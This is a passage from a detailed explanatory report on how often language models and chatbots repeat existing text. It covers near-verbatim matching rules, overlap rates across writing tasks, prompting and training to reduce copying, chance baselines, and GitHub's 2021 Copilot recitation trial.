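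A 30-word rule misses a passage of any length if one word in every 30 is changed, even though 97% of the words are the same. The merging procedure succeeds here because it joins the 14-word runs before it discards blocks shorter than 20 words. It also has a strict cutoff, so a 105-word passage with the same pattern of changes would not count, because only 98 of its words would match.

The 50-character rule is short enough to work well on lightly edited copies, but it also counts idioms and even long names. Raising the threshold removes these matches, along with more and more of the edited copies. Which error matters more depends on the purpose. Someone trying to prove that a model memorised a particular article can tolerate missed cases but not coincidences. A writer checking a draft for copied sentences may prefer a few false alarms to missed copies.

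### How much exact matching misses

Several teams have counted the same outputs under an exact rule and a looser one. Ippolito and colleagues repeated an earlier prefix test with their BLEU rule and found up to twice as many memorised passages as under exact matching. In *Gemma* (2024), Google reported counting roughly 50% more text under its 10% rule than under the exact rule. The gap is much larger in later Google models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a ratio of near-verbatim to exact matches of 14 for Gemini 1.5, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives one of roughly 24 for Gemma 3. There is therefore no fixed factor for converting an exact rate into a near-verbatim one. A high ratio also does not imply a high total, because the ratio can be large when the exact rate is very low.

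Cooper and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, running prefix tests with 10,000 Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They counted a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if its Levenshtein distance from the original was at most five tokens, the same 10% limit that Google uses. When the model always picked the most probable next token, it continued 0.61% of the passages exactly and 1.62% exactly or nearly so.

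But chatbots often draw tokens at random, so the team also wanted to add up the probabilities of every continuation within five edits of the original. There are too many to list, since even two substitutions in 50 tokens allow more than a trillion variants.

Their program instead extends the opening one token at a time and keeps the 20 most probable versions at each step. It ends with up to 800 continuations whose probabilities are known, and it adds up the probabilities of those that are near copies. The sum is a lower bound, because the program may have dropped other near copies. This takes about as much computing time as drawing 20 random continuations, whereas a reliable estimate from random draws can require 100,000 of them.

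The team found that the share of passages with a total probability of at least 0.1% rose from 1.42% for exact copies to 2.57% when near copies were included. The rates stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text newer than the training data, so the additional matches were not just coincidences.

Counting near copies can raise the measured chance of repetition far more for a single passage than it does on average. Given the opening of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B has a 14% chance of writing the exact continuation but at least a 72% chance of writing a near copy. For the larger Llama 2 70B, 4,324 passages from the novel reached the 0.1% threshold, 1,606 of them only because near copies counted. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact wording could not appear under the team's sampling method. Many of the differences are trivial, such as a space after a dash or a variant spelling.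 Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen several editions of the book.

All of these comparisons use prefix tests, so they do not measure how many near copies appear in answers to everyday requests. They also depend on knowing which text to expect. Edit distance compares two given texts, and nobody can calculate it between an answer and every passage in a corpus of trillions of words. Barmina and colleagues therefore search for exact spans first, then calculate near-verbatim recall for the documents that contain them. Aerni and colleagues relied on exact matches alone. Their short threshold reduces the number of near copies they miss, as the 120-word example shows, but heavier editing could still break a copied passage into pieces shorter than the 50-character threshold.

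### Paraphrase and human judgement

None of these rules reliably detects a paraphrase. "Store the batteries in a cool, dry place away from direct sunlight" means almost the same as "Keep batteries somewhere cool and dry, out of the sun", but their longest exact shared run is one word, and their longest common subsequence is just "batteries cool dry". A translation may share no words with its source. Two stories can have the same plot, order of scenes and twist without a single matching sentence.

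Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing from plagiarism detection tools, which match text more loosely. But a rule loose enough to catch paraphrases may also count knowledge as copying. Two correct answers to a question about battery storage will resemble each other even if their writers never saw the same page. Ippolito and colleagues say that the line between memorisation and knowledge of common facts is blurred, and that English prose and program code need different standards.

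Researchers could use human judgement to help set the threshold, by showing people pairs of passages, asking which ones they regard as copied, and choosing the value that agrees best with the answers. Research on image models has used a similar criterion, counting a reconstructed photograph as a success if a human worker can identify the person in it. The text thresholds described here have a weaker basis. Ippolito and colleagues chose 0.75 by inspecting examples, and doubt that a human judge would agree with every case it counts. Aerni and colleagues also looked at examples and call the boundary between common language and problematic copying "fuzzy and subjective". The argument for 50 tokens is that a match of that length is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a reader might still not notice it or object to it.

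American copyright law relies partly on how ordinary people respond. Lemley and Cooper explain that a copy need not be exact to infringe, and that courts ask whether two works are substantially similar. Federal courts in California and other western states compare objective features and then consider how a lay observer would respond. Federal courts in New York, where the Times case is pending, ask whether the defendant took so much of what pleases a lay audience that the copying was wrongful. Neither test sets a minimum number of words, so a passage can fall below every threshold in use and still infringe. A long match with a standard legal notice, however, may not matter to anyone.

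## How much existing web text do chatbots repeat in everyday writing tasks?

Aerni and colleagues estimated in November 2024 that 8–15% of chatbot text repeats existing web pages, and presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They calculated each answer's overlap rate, the share of its characters that fall within passages of at least 50 characters that match web text. The 8–15% range reflects differences between models. The rate varies more between tasks, so the result depends strongly on which tasks are chosen.

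### Fifteen tasks and eleven models

The team used 3,696 prompts, which cover 15 tasks in three types of writing.

| Type | Tasks with many prompts | Tasks with 20 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | Short stories (1,000) | Travel blog posts, personal blog posts, fictional letters, satire |
| Expository | Explanations for laypeople (1,000) | Encyclopedia articles, tutorials, news about events before the models' training cutoff, news about later events |
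| Argumentative | Film reviews (726), book reviews (750) | Persuasive essays, recommendation letters, statements of purpose |

The story ideas and the questions to explain came from two Reddit forums. The team wrote most of the prompts for the smaller tasks, such as a request for a satire about self-checkouts or a tutorial on changing a tire.

Eleven models answered them: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. Their developers have since released several newer generations.

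The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 0.7, a typical value in practice. For most of the smaller tasks, they collected five answers per prompt. When they repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most probable token, the overlap rates were only marginally higher. Before calculating the rates, they removed refusals, answers of fewer than 20 characters and requests that produced an error.

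### Differences between models and tasks

Claude 3 Opus had the highest average overlap rate, at just over 15%, and the Gemini models had the lowest, at around 7%. All the Claude and Llama models were above 10%. Gemini's low rate may partly reflect an output filter. Aerni and colleagues report that Google's service sometimes returned a "recitation" error instead of an answer, and they excluded responses that failed with errors. If the filter blocked the answers with the most copied text, the measured rate would understate how much the models copy.

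In every model, expository writing had the highest overlap rate, between three and ten times that of creative writing. Encyclopedia articles had the highest average of the 15 tasks, at more than 27%, followed by news about events before the training cutoff and tutorials. Short stories had the lowest, and half of them contained no match. Travel blog posts are also creative writing, but in half of them matches made up more than 5% of the text.

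This ranking is plausible, because an encyclopedia article about water has to state facts that thousands of pages already state in similar words, while a story doesn't have to include any particular facts. News articles about events before the training cutoff had almost twice the overlap rate of articles about later events, which suggests that memorisation also contributes to the overlap.

### What the matches contain

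Many of the matches are stock phrases, such as GPT-4o-mini's "The sun was setting, casting a warm orange glow ov", which is cut off at 50 characters. Aerni and colleagues caution that the overlap rate includes such phrases and that the longest matches are better evidence of memorisation.

The table lists the longest match from each model.

| Model | Request | Characters | Repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
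| Claude 3 Opus | Encyclopedia article about black holes | 1,170 | Wikipedia article |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Tutorial on setting up an Nginx web server | 1,024 | Server configuration file |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Encyclopedia article about water | 833 | Encyclopedic prose |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | Tutorial on programs with windows and buttons | 699 | The same sample program in both |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Tutorial on computer vision | 660 | Face detection program |
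| GPT-4o | Tutorial on the transformer, a type of neural network | 605 | Code for one component |
| GPT-4o-mini | Tutorial on computer vision | 513 | Object detection code |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | News article about gravitational waves | 401 | Text about the discovery |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Tutorial on a chat application | 237 | Setup code |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Tutorial on computer vision | 219 | Setup code |

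These all came from expository prompts, and eight of the eleven models' longest matches are code or configuration text, although no prompt explicitly asked for code. Some of the code is boilerplate that many programmers would write the same way. Other passages include variable names and comments that two people would be unlikely to choose independently. The prose passages are even harder to explain as coincidence. The black hole passage is 1,170 characters long, or roughly 180 words. OpenAI's o1-mini, which the team tested separately, repeated 413 characters in response to the same request, including two sentences that also appear in the Claude passage.

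An answer can also consist largely of existing text without containing one long copied passage. In a tutorial about changing a tire, a sentence about raising the car matched a wheel retailer's website, and the lug nut instructions that followed matched a page from the tire manufacturer Bridgestone. A few answers had overlap rates close to 100%, often because the model had combined long passages from several sources.

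Some matches are quotations, which readers may want word for word if the attribution is correct. GPT-4 Turbo correctly credited the National Weather Service with a statement about Hurricane Harvey. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less reliable when the team asked for a news article about the founding of OpenAI. One answer attributed a sentence from the company's founding announcement to Elon Musk, and another included a different sentence from the announcement in a quotation from Greg Brockman, another founder. The overlap rate counts correct and false quotations alike, since it measures only whether the words exist elsewhere.

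### Logged conversations

Aerni and colleagues also checked 58,164 conversations from WildChat and 14,675 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot logs, because their own prompts were less varied than real use. They searched for matches in the recorded answers instead of generating new ones. The overlap rates were similar to those in the main experiment.

This is important support for the main result because real users chose the tasks. But the sample includes only the first exchange of each conversation, only English, and only answers of at least 500 characters, so it leaves out short replies, follow-up questions and long working sessions. None of the filters removed requests for existing text, such as song lyrics or a software licence. Researchers collected both sets of logs through free public websites, whose visitors may use chatbots differently from paying customers.

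The logs come from even older models than those in the main experiment. All the WildChat answers are from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 69% of the LMSYS answers are from a single model, Llama 2 13B. The tasks also differ from those in the main experiment. Similar rates show that substantial overlap also occurs with other prompts, but they don't show that the team's prompts represent ordinary use. For example, if the older models copied more and the users' tasks led to less copying, the two differences could cancel out.

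### Tests on newer models

Later researchers have borrowed parts of this method, but their figures don't update the 8–15%. *StoryScope* (2026), which compares stories by humans and language models, checks for memorised text in stories by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models. It compares each generated story with one human story on the same premise and flags pairs that share a string of 13 words or have more extensive overlap, after allowing for what unrelated stories share. Only 352 of 50,672 comparisons, or 0.70%, met either criterion. This suggests that the models rarely copied the paired story, but the check can't detect sentences copied from elsewhere on the web. Stories also had the least overlap of any task in 2024.

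*CreativityPrism* (2025) includes a measure that uses a large reference corpus. For each string length from 5 to 12 words, it calculates the share of an output's words that fall outside any string of that length found in the corpus, then averages these shares. Its prompts are the first lines of existing books, poems and speeches, so they resemble a prefix test more than an everyday request. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) adapts the overlap rate to models trained to imitate particular authors. It lowers the threshold to 25 characters and searches the models' own training texts instead of the web. Barmina and colleagues tested a newer model, OLMo 3 32B, against its full training corpus, but they used a base model, not a chatbot.

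### How the mix of tasks sets the average

Aerni and colleagues give each task equal weight in their averages:

average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₅) / 15

Here r₁ to r₁₅ are the average overlap rates for the 15 tasks. Eleven of the tasks have only 20 prompts each, and together they make up 6% of the prompts but 73% of the weight in the average. Weighting every prompt equally would give a considerably lower result, because the four tasks with hundreds of prompts are all among the eight with the least overlap. Weighting the tasks equally prevents stories and reviews from dominating the result, but it doesn't reproduce the mix of tasks in real use.

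Aaron Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, 24% concerned writing, and these two topics and searches for information together made up 77%. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) adds that two thirds of writing requests involved changing text that the user supplied. Only about 8% of all messages therefore asked for new writing, which most of the 15 tasks require.

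To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a model's overlap rate averages 10% when the three types of writing count equally. If its expository rate is three to ten times its creative rate, and its argumentative rate is between them, the expository rate must be about 13–25%. The example below uses 17% for expository, 10% for argumentative and 3% for creative writing. For new writing it uses 6.5%, the midpoint of the argumentative and creative rates. For edited text it assumes 2%, because most of the matching text would come from the user's prompt and wouldn't count.

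| Use | Share of messages | Rate if questions resemble the average expository task | Rate if questions resemble the Reddit explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance and information | 53% | 17% | 8% |
| Editing the user's text | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| New writing | 8% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Weighted average | 77% | 13% | 7% |

The same model could have a rate of 7%, 10% or 13%, depending only on the tasks. The result depends mainly on how chatbots answer questions, because questions make up most of the traffic. The 8% in the last column is an assumption based on the Reddit explanations, for which no family of models had a median above 7.5%.

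The lower figure seems more realistic for much of this traffic. forklightning, a newsletter by a co-author of the ChatGPT study, reports that 52% of messages in July 2025 sought information or advice rather than a finished piece of work. These questions resemble the Reddit explanations more than requests for an encyclopedia article. But practical guidance includes how-to advice, which resembles the tutorials, a task with high overlap. The calculation excludes the remaining 23% of messages, including 4.2% about programming.

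Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages within a year, while requests for information increased. This shift can change the overall rate of reproduction even if the models stay the same. The 8–15% range is therefore best read as a result for a particular set of writing tasks, not as the share of all chatbot text that repeats existing web text.

### Asking for original wording

The simplest way to reduce reproduction is to ask for original text. Aerni and colleagues tested this on the eleven tasks with 20 prompts each, using two system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before the conversation. One was a lightly adapted version of Anthropic's July 2024 system prompt for Claude, which mentions accuracy and fairness but not originality. The other instructed the model to produce "completely original" content that nobody could find by searching online for a few words of it.

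Anthropic's general instructions lowered overlap rates slightly but consistently. The main experiment used no system prompt, but commercial chatbots normally have one, so the published rates may be slightly too high for the products of the time. The request for originality usually had a larger effect, reducing the average overlap rate from about 16% to about 6% for the Llama 3.1 models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models.

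Neither prompt eliminated long copies. With the general instructions, matches of more than about 100 characters were as common as before. The request for originality made long matches rarer and shortened the longest one, but models still occasionally repeated 600–700 characters.

The average can fall while these cases remain because they contribute little to it. Most of the overlap consists of short matches. A model has many alternatives to a stock phrase but almost none to a strongly memorised passage. Suppose a request for originality halves the odds of the familiar token at every step. The table compares a 12-token stock phrase, in which each token has a probability of 80%, with a memorised passage of 160 tokens (about 660 characters), in which each has a probability of 99.9%.

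| | Stock phrase | Memorised passage |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token, before and after | 80% → 67% | 99.9% → 99.8% |
| Probability of the whole text, before and after | 7% → 0.8% | 85% → 73% |

The stock phrase becomes nine times less likely, while the memorised passage remains the most likely continuation once the model has begun it. These numbers are invented, and a real instruction would not affect every token equally, but the example matches the pattern in the experiment. A model without a search tool also cannot check whether a sentence already exists online. In a server tutorial, the configuration has to work, which can conflict with a request for originality.

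### Training against reproduction

Developers can also train a model to avoid memorised wording. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, gave a model the openings of a million web documents and selected the 16,000 passages that it continued most faithfully. Another model paraphrased each passage. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase *y* to the original *x* by minimising

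loss = −log σ(β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)])

In this formula, π is the probability of a text under the model during training, and π₀ is its probability before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more probable than it was before training, or the original becomes less probable.

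To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues had models write stories, poems and speeches and calculated the percentage of 11-grams in the output that also occur in the Pile corpus. An 11-gram is a run of 11 words or tokens, about 45–60 characters, so this measure is close to the 50-character threshold. For the base model Llama 3.1 8B, the percentage fell from 17.3% to 12.9%. Training the same model to forget a set of books stopped nearly all reproduction of those books but only reduced the percentage for creative writing to 16.9%.

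Ordinary assistant training had a larger effect than either method. Tulu 3 8B, an assistant other researchers built from the same base model, began at 8.7%. The table shows the effects of further measures and how often the model could still quote the opening of a well-known book or poem on request.

| Version of Tulu 3 8B | 11-grams found in the Pile | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7% | 28.0% |
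| With an instruction not to copy | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Trained with a switch, copying off | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Trained with a switch, copying on | 8.6% | 27.5% |

The plain instruction reduced wanted quotations more than unwanted copying. This seems to conflict with the 2024 study, in which prompting had a large effect on Llama 3.1, but the assistants, instructions and tasks were different. Creative writing also has less overlap to remove than tutorials and encyclopedia articles.

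The switch is a system prompt that reads either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No". During training, the model learned to prefer the original wording with "Yes" and the paraphrase with "No". The model can quote memorised text when copying is on, so that text is still in its parameters. With copying off, the model also did worse on tests of following instructions, and its score on one of them fell from 32.8 to 23.9.

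Training changed longer matches more than shorter ones. For Tulu's speeches, the share of 11-grams found in the Pile fell from 16.8% to 10.6%, while the share of 5-grams stayed at 98.4%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to depart from a memorised passage after repeating part of it. If so, training might also stop some of the very long copies that prompting doesn't prevent, but they didn't measure matches of hundreds of characters in ordinary writing. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and larger models tend to memorise more.

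More aggressive training against copying can damage a model. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.1 8B memorise five novels, then trained it to prefer a refusal to a copied passage. Given the opening of a passage, the model reproduced an average of 26.3% of the continuation nearly verbatim before this training and 0.2% after it. But 58% of its answers to simple factual questions about the books became repetitive loops, compared with 10–14% for a second model, Mistral 7B. The researchers also tested a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to detect likely copying and replaces the answer with a refusal. It lowered the near-verbatim share to 2.9% without changing the model, but also blocked 84% of requests to describe events in the books. These percentages don't apply to everyday requests, because the experiments used deliberately memorised books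 and prompts designed to extract them.

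## How much of the overlap is chance?

In one answer that Aerni and colleagues collected, GPT-4 Turbo wrote "As days turned into months, and months into years,". The phrase is 50 characters long and occurs on the web, so it counts as a match. A novelist who had never read those pages could have written it too. Some of the 8–15% overlap is therefore chance, and would occur even if the model had never seen the matching text.

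Nobody can directly observe how much of the overlap is chance, because the model under test has already seen the text. Researchers instead estimate it using human writing, answers about events after the training cutoff, passages newer than the training data, and models retrained without certain passages. These methods don't all measure the same thing, and their results differ widely.

### People writing on the same tasks

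Aerni and colleagues also searched their web collection for wording from human texts. They used 1,000 short stories and 1,000 explanations, each a reply of about 500 words on the Reddit forums that had supplied their prompts, and 4,388 IMDb reviews of well-known films. All of these texts date from May 2024 or later, long after the web collection ends, so none could match a copy of itself.

The human texts had a median overlap rate of zero on all three tasks. The chatbots' medians were as high as 7.5%. Only OpenAI's GPT models had a median of zero, and only on stories.

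Many human texts repeat existing wording, even though the median is zero. For their perplexity comparison, the team drew at most one matching 50-character snippet from each text. They found one in 2,027 of the 6,388 human texts (32%) and in 34,268 of about 50,000 chatbot answers (68%). The mix of tasks differs, since more than two thirds of the human texts are film reviews, but the figures suggest that chatbots produce at least one match about twice as often as people do.

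The matched snippets had a median perplexity of 278 in human writing and 282 in chatbot output, so a typical chatbot match is about as predictable as a typical human one. For snippets of this length, much of the difference in overlap may come from chatbots using more stock wording.

Film reviews were an exception, with a median overlap rate of zero but an average above 7%, as high as the overall rate for Google's Gemini models. Aerni and colleagues traced the 135 reviews with an overlap rate of at least 80% and found that 101 contained copies of older IMDb reviews and another 21 copied reviews from other websites. They conclude that plagiarism inflates the human average and that the true gap between people and chatbots is larger than measured.

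The plagiarism they identified explains only part of that average. If every review counts equally, 135 reviews out of 4,388 can add at most 3.1 percentage points, and the others must average about 4%. Some of those may be partial copies, and others may share only plot details, actors' names and the stock phrases of film criticism. For this task, innocent human overlap could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about 4%.

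A human baseline has problems that more data would not solve. People remember what they have read, so their overlap isn't pure coincidence. A Reddit user who explains why the sky is blue may also add jokes, slang and typing errors, which can break up a match. A chatbot's more conventional prose would match more web pages even if the model had memorised no particular passage. The comparison is good evidence that chatbots repeat existing wording more than people do, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from memorisation and how much from style.

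Other researchers make the same comparison by measuring novelty, the share of a text's phrases that do not occur in the searched collection, as Merrill, Elazar and Smith do in their Rusty-DAWG study. Aerni and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, which used a method called RAVEN, and a 2024 study by Ximing Lu and colleagues, which searched for shorter phrases in a smaller index of the web. A baseline is essential when the phrases are short. Almost all the human texts, like the chatbot answers, had a match of at least 30 characters on the web, so the presence of such a match is not by itself evidence of memorisation.

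### Events before and after the training cutoff

Comparing outputs from the same model avoids the problem of style. In Aerni and colleagues' news tasks, the overlap rate was almost twice as high for 20 events before the training cutoff as for 20 events after it.

At face value, about half of the overlap in articles about known events would have occurred anyway. That half isn't all coincidence, because, as the team points out, a model can reproduce text from older articles when it writes about a new event. For example, an article about this year's hurricane could include a memorised sentence about an earlier one.

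The other half may not all come from memory. The web collection includes pages about earlier events in the test, such as Hurricane Harvey in 2017, but none about the later events, which happened long after the collection ends. Any article about Harvey has to mention where and when the storm made landfall, so a reporter working only from notes would probably match some web pages too. The comparison therefore changes both what the model has seen and what the search can find.

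Human articles about the same 40 events would help separate these effects, but the study has no human baseline for news. With 20 events in each group, a few unusual topics could also shift the ratio. The "almost twice" figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how much memorisation contributes.

### Passages the model has never seen

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared passages that a model had seen with similar passages that it had not. They gave the base model OLMo 2 32B a prefix test on 5,000 passages of each kind. The seen passages came from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and the unseen passages came from entries dated 2024. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage, always picked the most probable next token, and had to match the original ending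 exactly.

If both sets are equally predictable, a model without any memorised passages should complete the same share of each. The share of matches that chance could explain is then

share = u / s

where u is the completion rate for unseen passages and s is the rate for seen ones.

| Length of the ending | Seen passages completed | Unseen passages completed | Share that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
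| 1 token | 65% | 58% | 89% |
| 3 tokens | about 32% | about 22% | about 70% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% | 3% |

The model produced 10-token matches on about a quarter as many unseen passages, which it could not have memorised, as seen ones. A researcher who tested only seen passages might therefore wrongly attribute all of the matches to memorisation. The ratio applies to the whole set and doesn't show which individual matches are due to chance.

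At 50 tokens, only 37 seen passages and one unseen passage matched. Cooper and colleagues' estimate of the share due to chance is about 5% because their method adds one to the number of unseen matches as a precaution. They also found that the single unseen match contained text from before the cutoff, which leaves no chance matches. Zero matches in about 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.06%, so chance could explain anywhere from none to about 8% of the 50-token matches.

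A test that only counts completions ignores passages that the model almost completed. The team therefore also calculated the probability that the model would write each exact ending when it drew tokens at random. They then ranked each seen passage against the unseen ones:

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

N is the number of unseen passages, and k is the number of those whose endings are at least as probable as the seen passage's ending. If k is 4 and N is 5,000, p is about 0.1%. A low p means that ordinary predictability is a poor explanation for the high probability of the seen passage's ending.

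To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, the team had to require a probability above 95% for a 10-token ending, because the model could predict some unseen endings of that length almost with certainty. A 50-token ending needed a probability of only about one in 110,000. After subtracting the expected false alarms, the team counted 1.06% of the 10-token endings and 2.64% of the 50-token endings as memorised. The model reproduced short endings far more often, but those matches were weaker evidence of memorisation.

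Comparing seen with unseen passages also reveals tests that don't measure memory. When the team asked the assistant version of the model to repeat a passage word for word, it succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 seen passages and 70.6% of 3,000 unseen ones. The model was copying from the prompt, so the comparison correctly shows no sign of memorisation.

It is hard to be sure that a passage is unseen, because people reuse old text in new Wikipedia entries, and 12 of the 5,000 newer passages contained some. A model can give such passages very high probabilities, which raises the threshold for counting seen passages as memorised. At the strictest setting, the team counted 0.44% of the seen 50-token endings as memorised with those 12 passages in the comparison and 3.06% without them. They couldn't remove reused text from the comparison for endings of one or two tokens, because nearly every ending that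 short probably occurs somewhere in older text.

Books need a different comparison because no date range contains thousands of similar ones. Cooper and colleagues matched each book with a newer one by the same author. For *The Hunger Games*, they used Suzanne Collins's 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and other older text. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 53% of *The Hunger Games* a higher probability than any passage in the remaining text of the newer novel, so Collins's style alone doesn't explain the higher probabilities. For Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, only one passage had a higher probability than every passage in his newer novel. Many passages that pass this test are still far too improbable to appear in an everyday answer.

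A chance baseline also depends on the model. With a common sampling method that allows only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could have written 6.4% of the unseen 50-token endings, and the 32-billion-parameter model could have written 10.4%. Larger models tend to predict unseen text better, so a baseline from a small or old model could make a newer one appear to have memorised more than it has.

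Chance should explain more of the short matches in ordinary use than in the Wikipedia test, though the test can't show how much more. A prefix test counts a match only if the model writes the one ending that follows in a particular document, while a search of an everyday answer counts a match with anything in 10 terabytes of text. The phrase about days turning into months would fail almost every prefix test, but it matches the web wherever it appears in an answer. So although ten tokens is close to the 50-character threshold for everyday answers, the Wikipedia test doesn't show that chance explains about a quarter of the 8–15%. Chance matches become less of a problem as passages get longer.

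### Training again without the passage

The most direct way to test whether a model must be trained on a passage to reproduce it is to retrain the model without that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, using small models and 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it wrote the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages.

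The team then deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed 40% of them. Models of three other sizes completed between 40% and 48%.

Deleting exact copies leaves near-copies in place, so the team also tried stricter filters. These deleted every stretch of 50 tokens that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the passages.

| What the filter deleted | Training text kept | Passages still completed |
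|---|---|---|
| Exact copies only | 99.95% | 40% |
| Text sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8% |
| Text sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Text sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69% | 1.1% |

After exact copies were deleted, many of the completed passages were quotations or standard website text with near-duplicates elsewhere in the corpus. One was from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages reproduced with small differences in wording or capitalisation. Another was an advertisement for custom essays that appeared on many pages with only the essay title changed. Shorter fragments of a passage could also remain in other documents. With the strictest filter, most of the remaining examples were patterns that a model can continue without having seen that text, such as the ten times table, the alphabet or a list of months.

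Liu and colleagues found no case in which the model had come up with the wording of an ordinary passage creatively. They searched for similar training text for only a few randomly chosen passages, because the search took a lot of resources. They found near-duplicates of every one. They also used three indirect measures of whether a passage was a simple pattern, including classification by another language model. All three suggested more simple patterns under stricter filters.

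The strictest filter deleted almost a third of the training text, so the new model differed from the old one in much more than its exposure to the passages. Some completions may have disappeared because the new model had less ordinary text to learn from.

Cooper and colleagues reject the conclusion that the 40% figure makes long matches poor evidence of memorisation. They argue that a model that has seen a near-duplicate has seen the text, so Liu and colleagues' "unseen" passages include many that the model could have memorised. The evidence on near-duplicates supports this objection, and Liu and colleagues say that many of the passages were still in the training data under a broader definition. Liu and colleagues are challenging the practice of searching for shared strings to decide whether a model has seen a text.

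Liu and colleagues trained existing models on up to 2,000 scrambled versions of a text that was too new to be in their original training data. In one series, they replaced every second token with a random one, so no two neighbouring tokens of the original remained together. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word. A search of the extra training data for a copied sentence would have found nothing, although the data contained enough information to reproduce the text. The scrambling was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often anything similar happens with ordinary web text.

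Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the retraining experiment with OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. To save on training costs, they combined the experiment with nine others in a single run on 210 billion tokens. They checked for interference between the experiments and found it negligible. The model completed 74.4% of the test passages without having seen them verbatim.

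This confirms that the effect occurs in another model, but it doesn't show how large the effect typically is. The run used a different corpus and about six times as many tokens, so the model may have had more near-duplicates to learn from. The percentage also depends on the test passages, and will be higher for a set full of website templates than for one of distinctive prose.

### Which comparison answers which question

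"Chance" means something different in each of these comparisons. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about jury trials and the answer includes a long stretch of the Sixth Amendment. A law student might quote the same words, so the match would not be unusual for a human writer. But a model that had never encountered the amendment would be very unlikely to produce that passage, so the match is evidence of memorisation. Retraining the model without one of the web pages that contain the passage would probably not change the answer, because many other pages contain it too.

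Human writing on the same task is the right comparison for a reader who wants to know whether chatbots are less original than people. The comparison would be more convincing if the people wrote in a similar style and had no access to the web. A court deciding whether a model memorised a newspaper article needs similar articles that can't have been in the training data, preferably from the same newspaper. Retraining a model without a publisher's pages would test whether withdrawing them stops the model from repeating them, but only the developer of a large model could afford it. Comparing earlier and later events takes few resources and doesn't require access to the training data, but the searched collection has to cover both sets of events equally well.

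None of these results provides a figure to subtract from the 8–15%. Style affects the human baseline, and the tests with unseen passages and retraining use prompts taken from existing documents. Researchers could instead compare the same everyday answers with two web collections of equal size and similar content, one from before the training cutoff and one from after it. Matches found only in the newer collection would give an estimate of chance overlap. Researchers would first have to remove text in the newer collection that repeats older text, as well as pages written by chatbots.

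## How often do coding assistants repeat existing code?

Program code makes up most of the longest matches that Aerni and colleagues found in chatbot answers, and coding assistants write little else. The earliest measurement of unprompted reproduction in real use comes from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers keep their projects in collections of files called repositories. In 2021, GitHub was developing Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines of code while a programmer types. (Microsoft also uses the name Copilot for a general chatbot.)

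### GitHub's 2021 trial

Nearly 300 employees used an early version of Copilot in their daily work. *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (GitHub, 2021) reports what GitHub engineer Albert Ziegler found in the 453,780 Python suggestions they received by 7 May 2021. The suggestions covered 396 user weeks, where a user week is a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python code.

Ziegler used a program to compare the suggestions with Copilot's actual training code rather than a proxy corpus. The program kept suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with that code. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, but spaces and line breaks did not. An average line has about ten such words, so the threshold was roughly six lines. Code that the user had already typed counted towards the length because Copilot might have helped to write it. Aerni and colleagues instead subtracted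 text that came from the prompt.

Ziegler then sorted the matches by hand.

| Step | Suggestions left |
|---|---|
| All Python suggestions | 453,780 |
| Keep those sharing at least 60 "words" with the training code | 473 |
| Remove near-repeats of another match | 185 |
| Remove repetitive text, standard lists and standard solutions | 41 |

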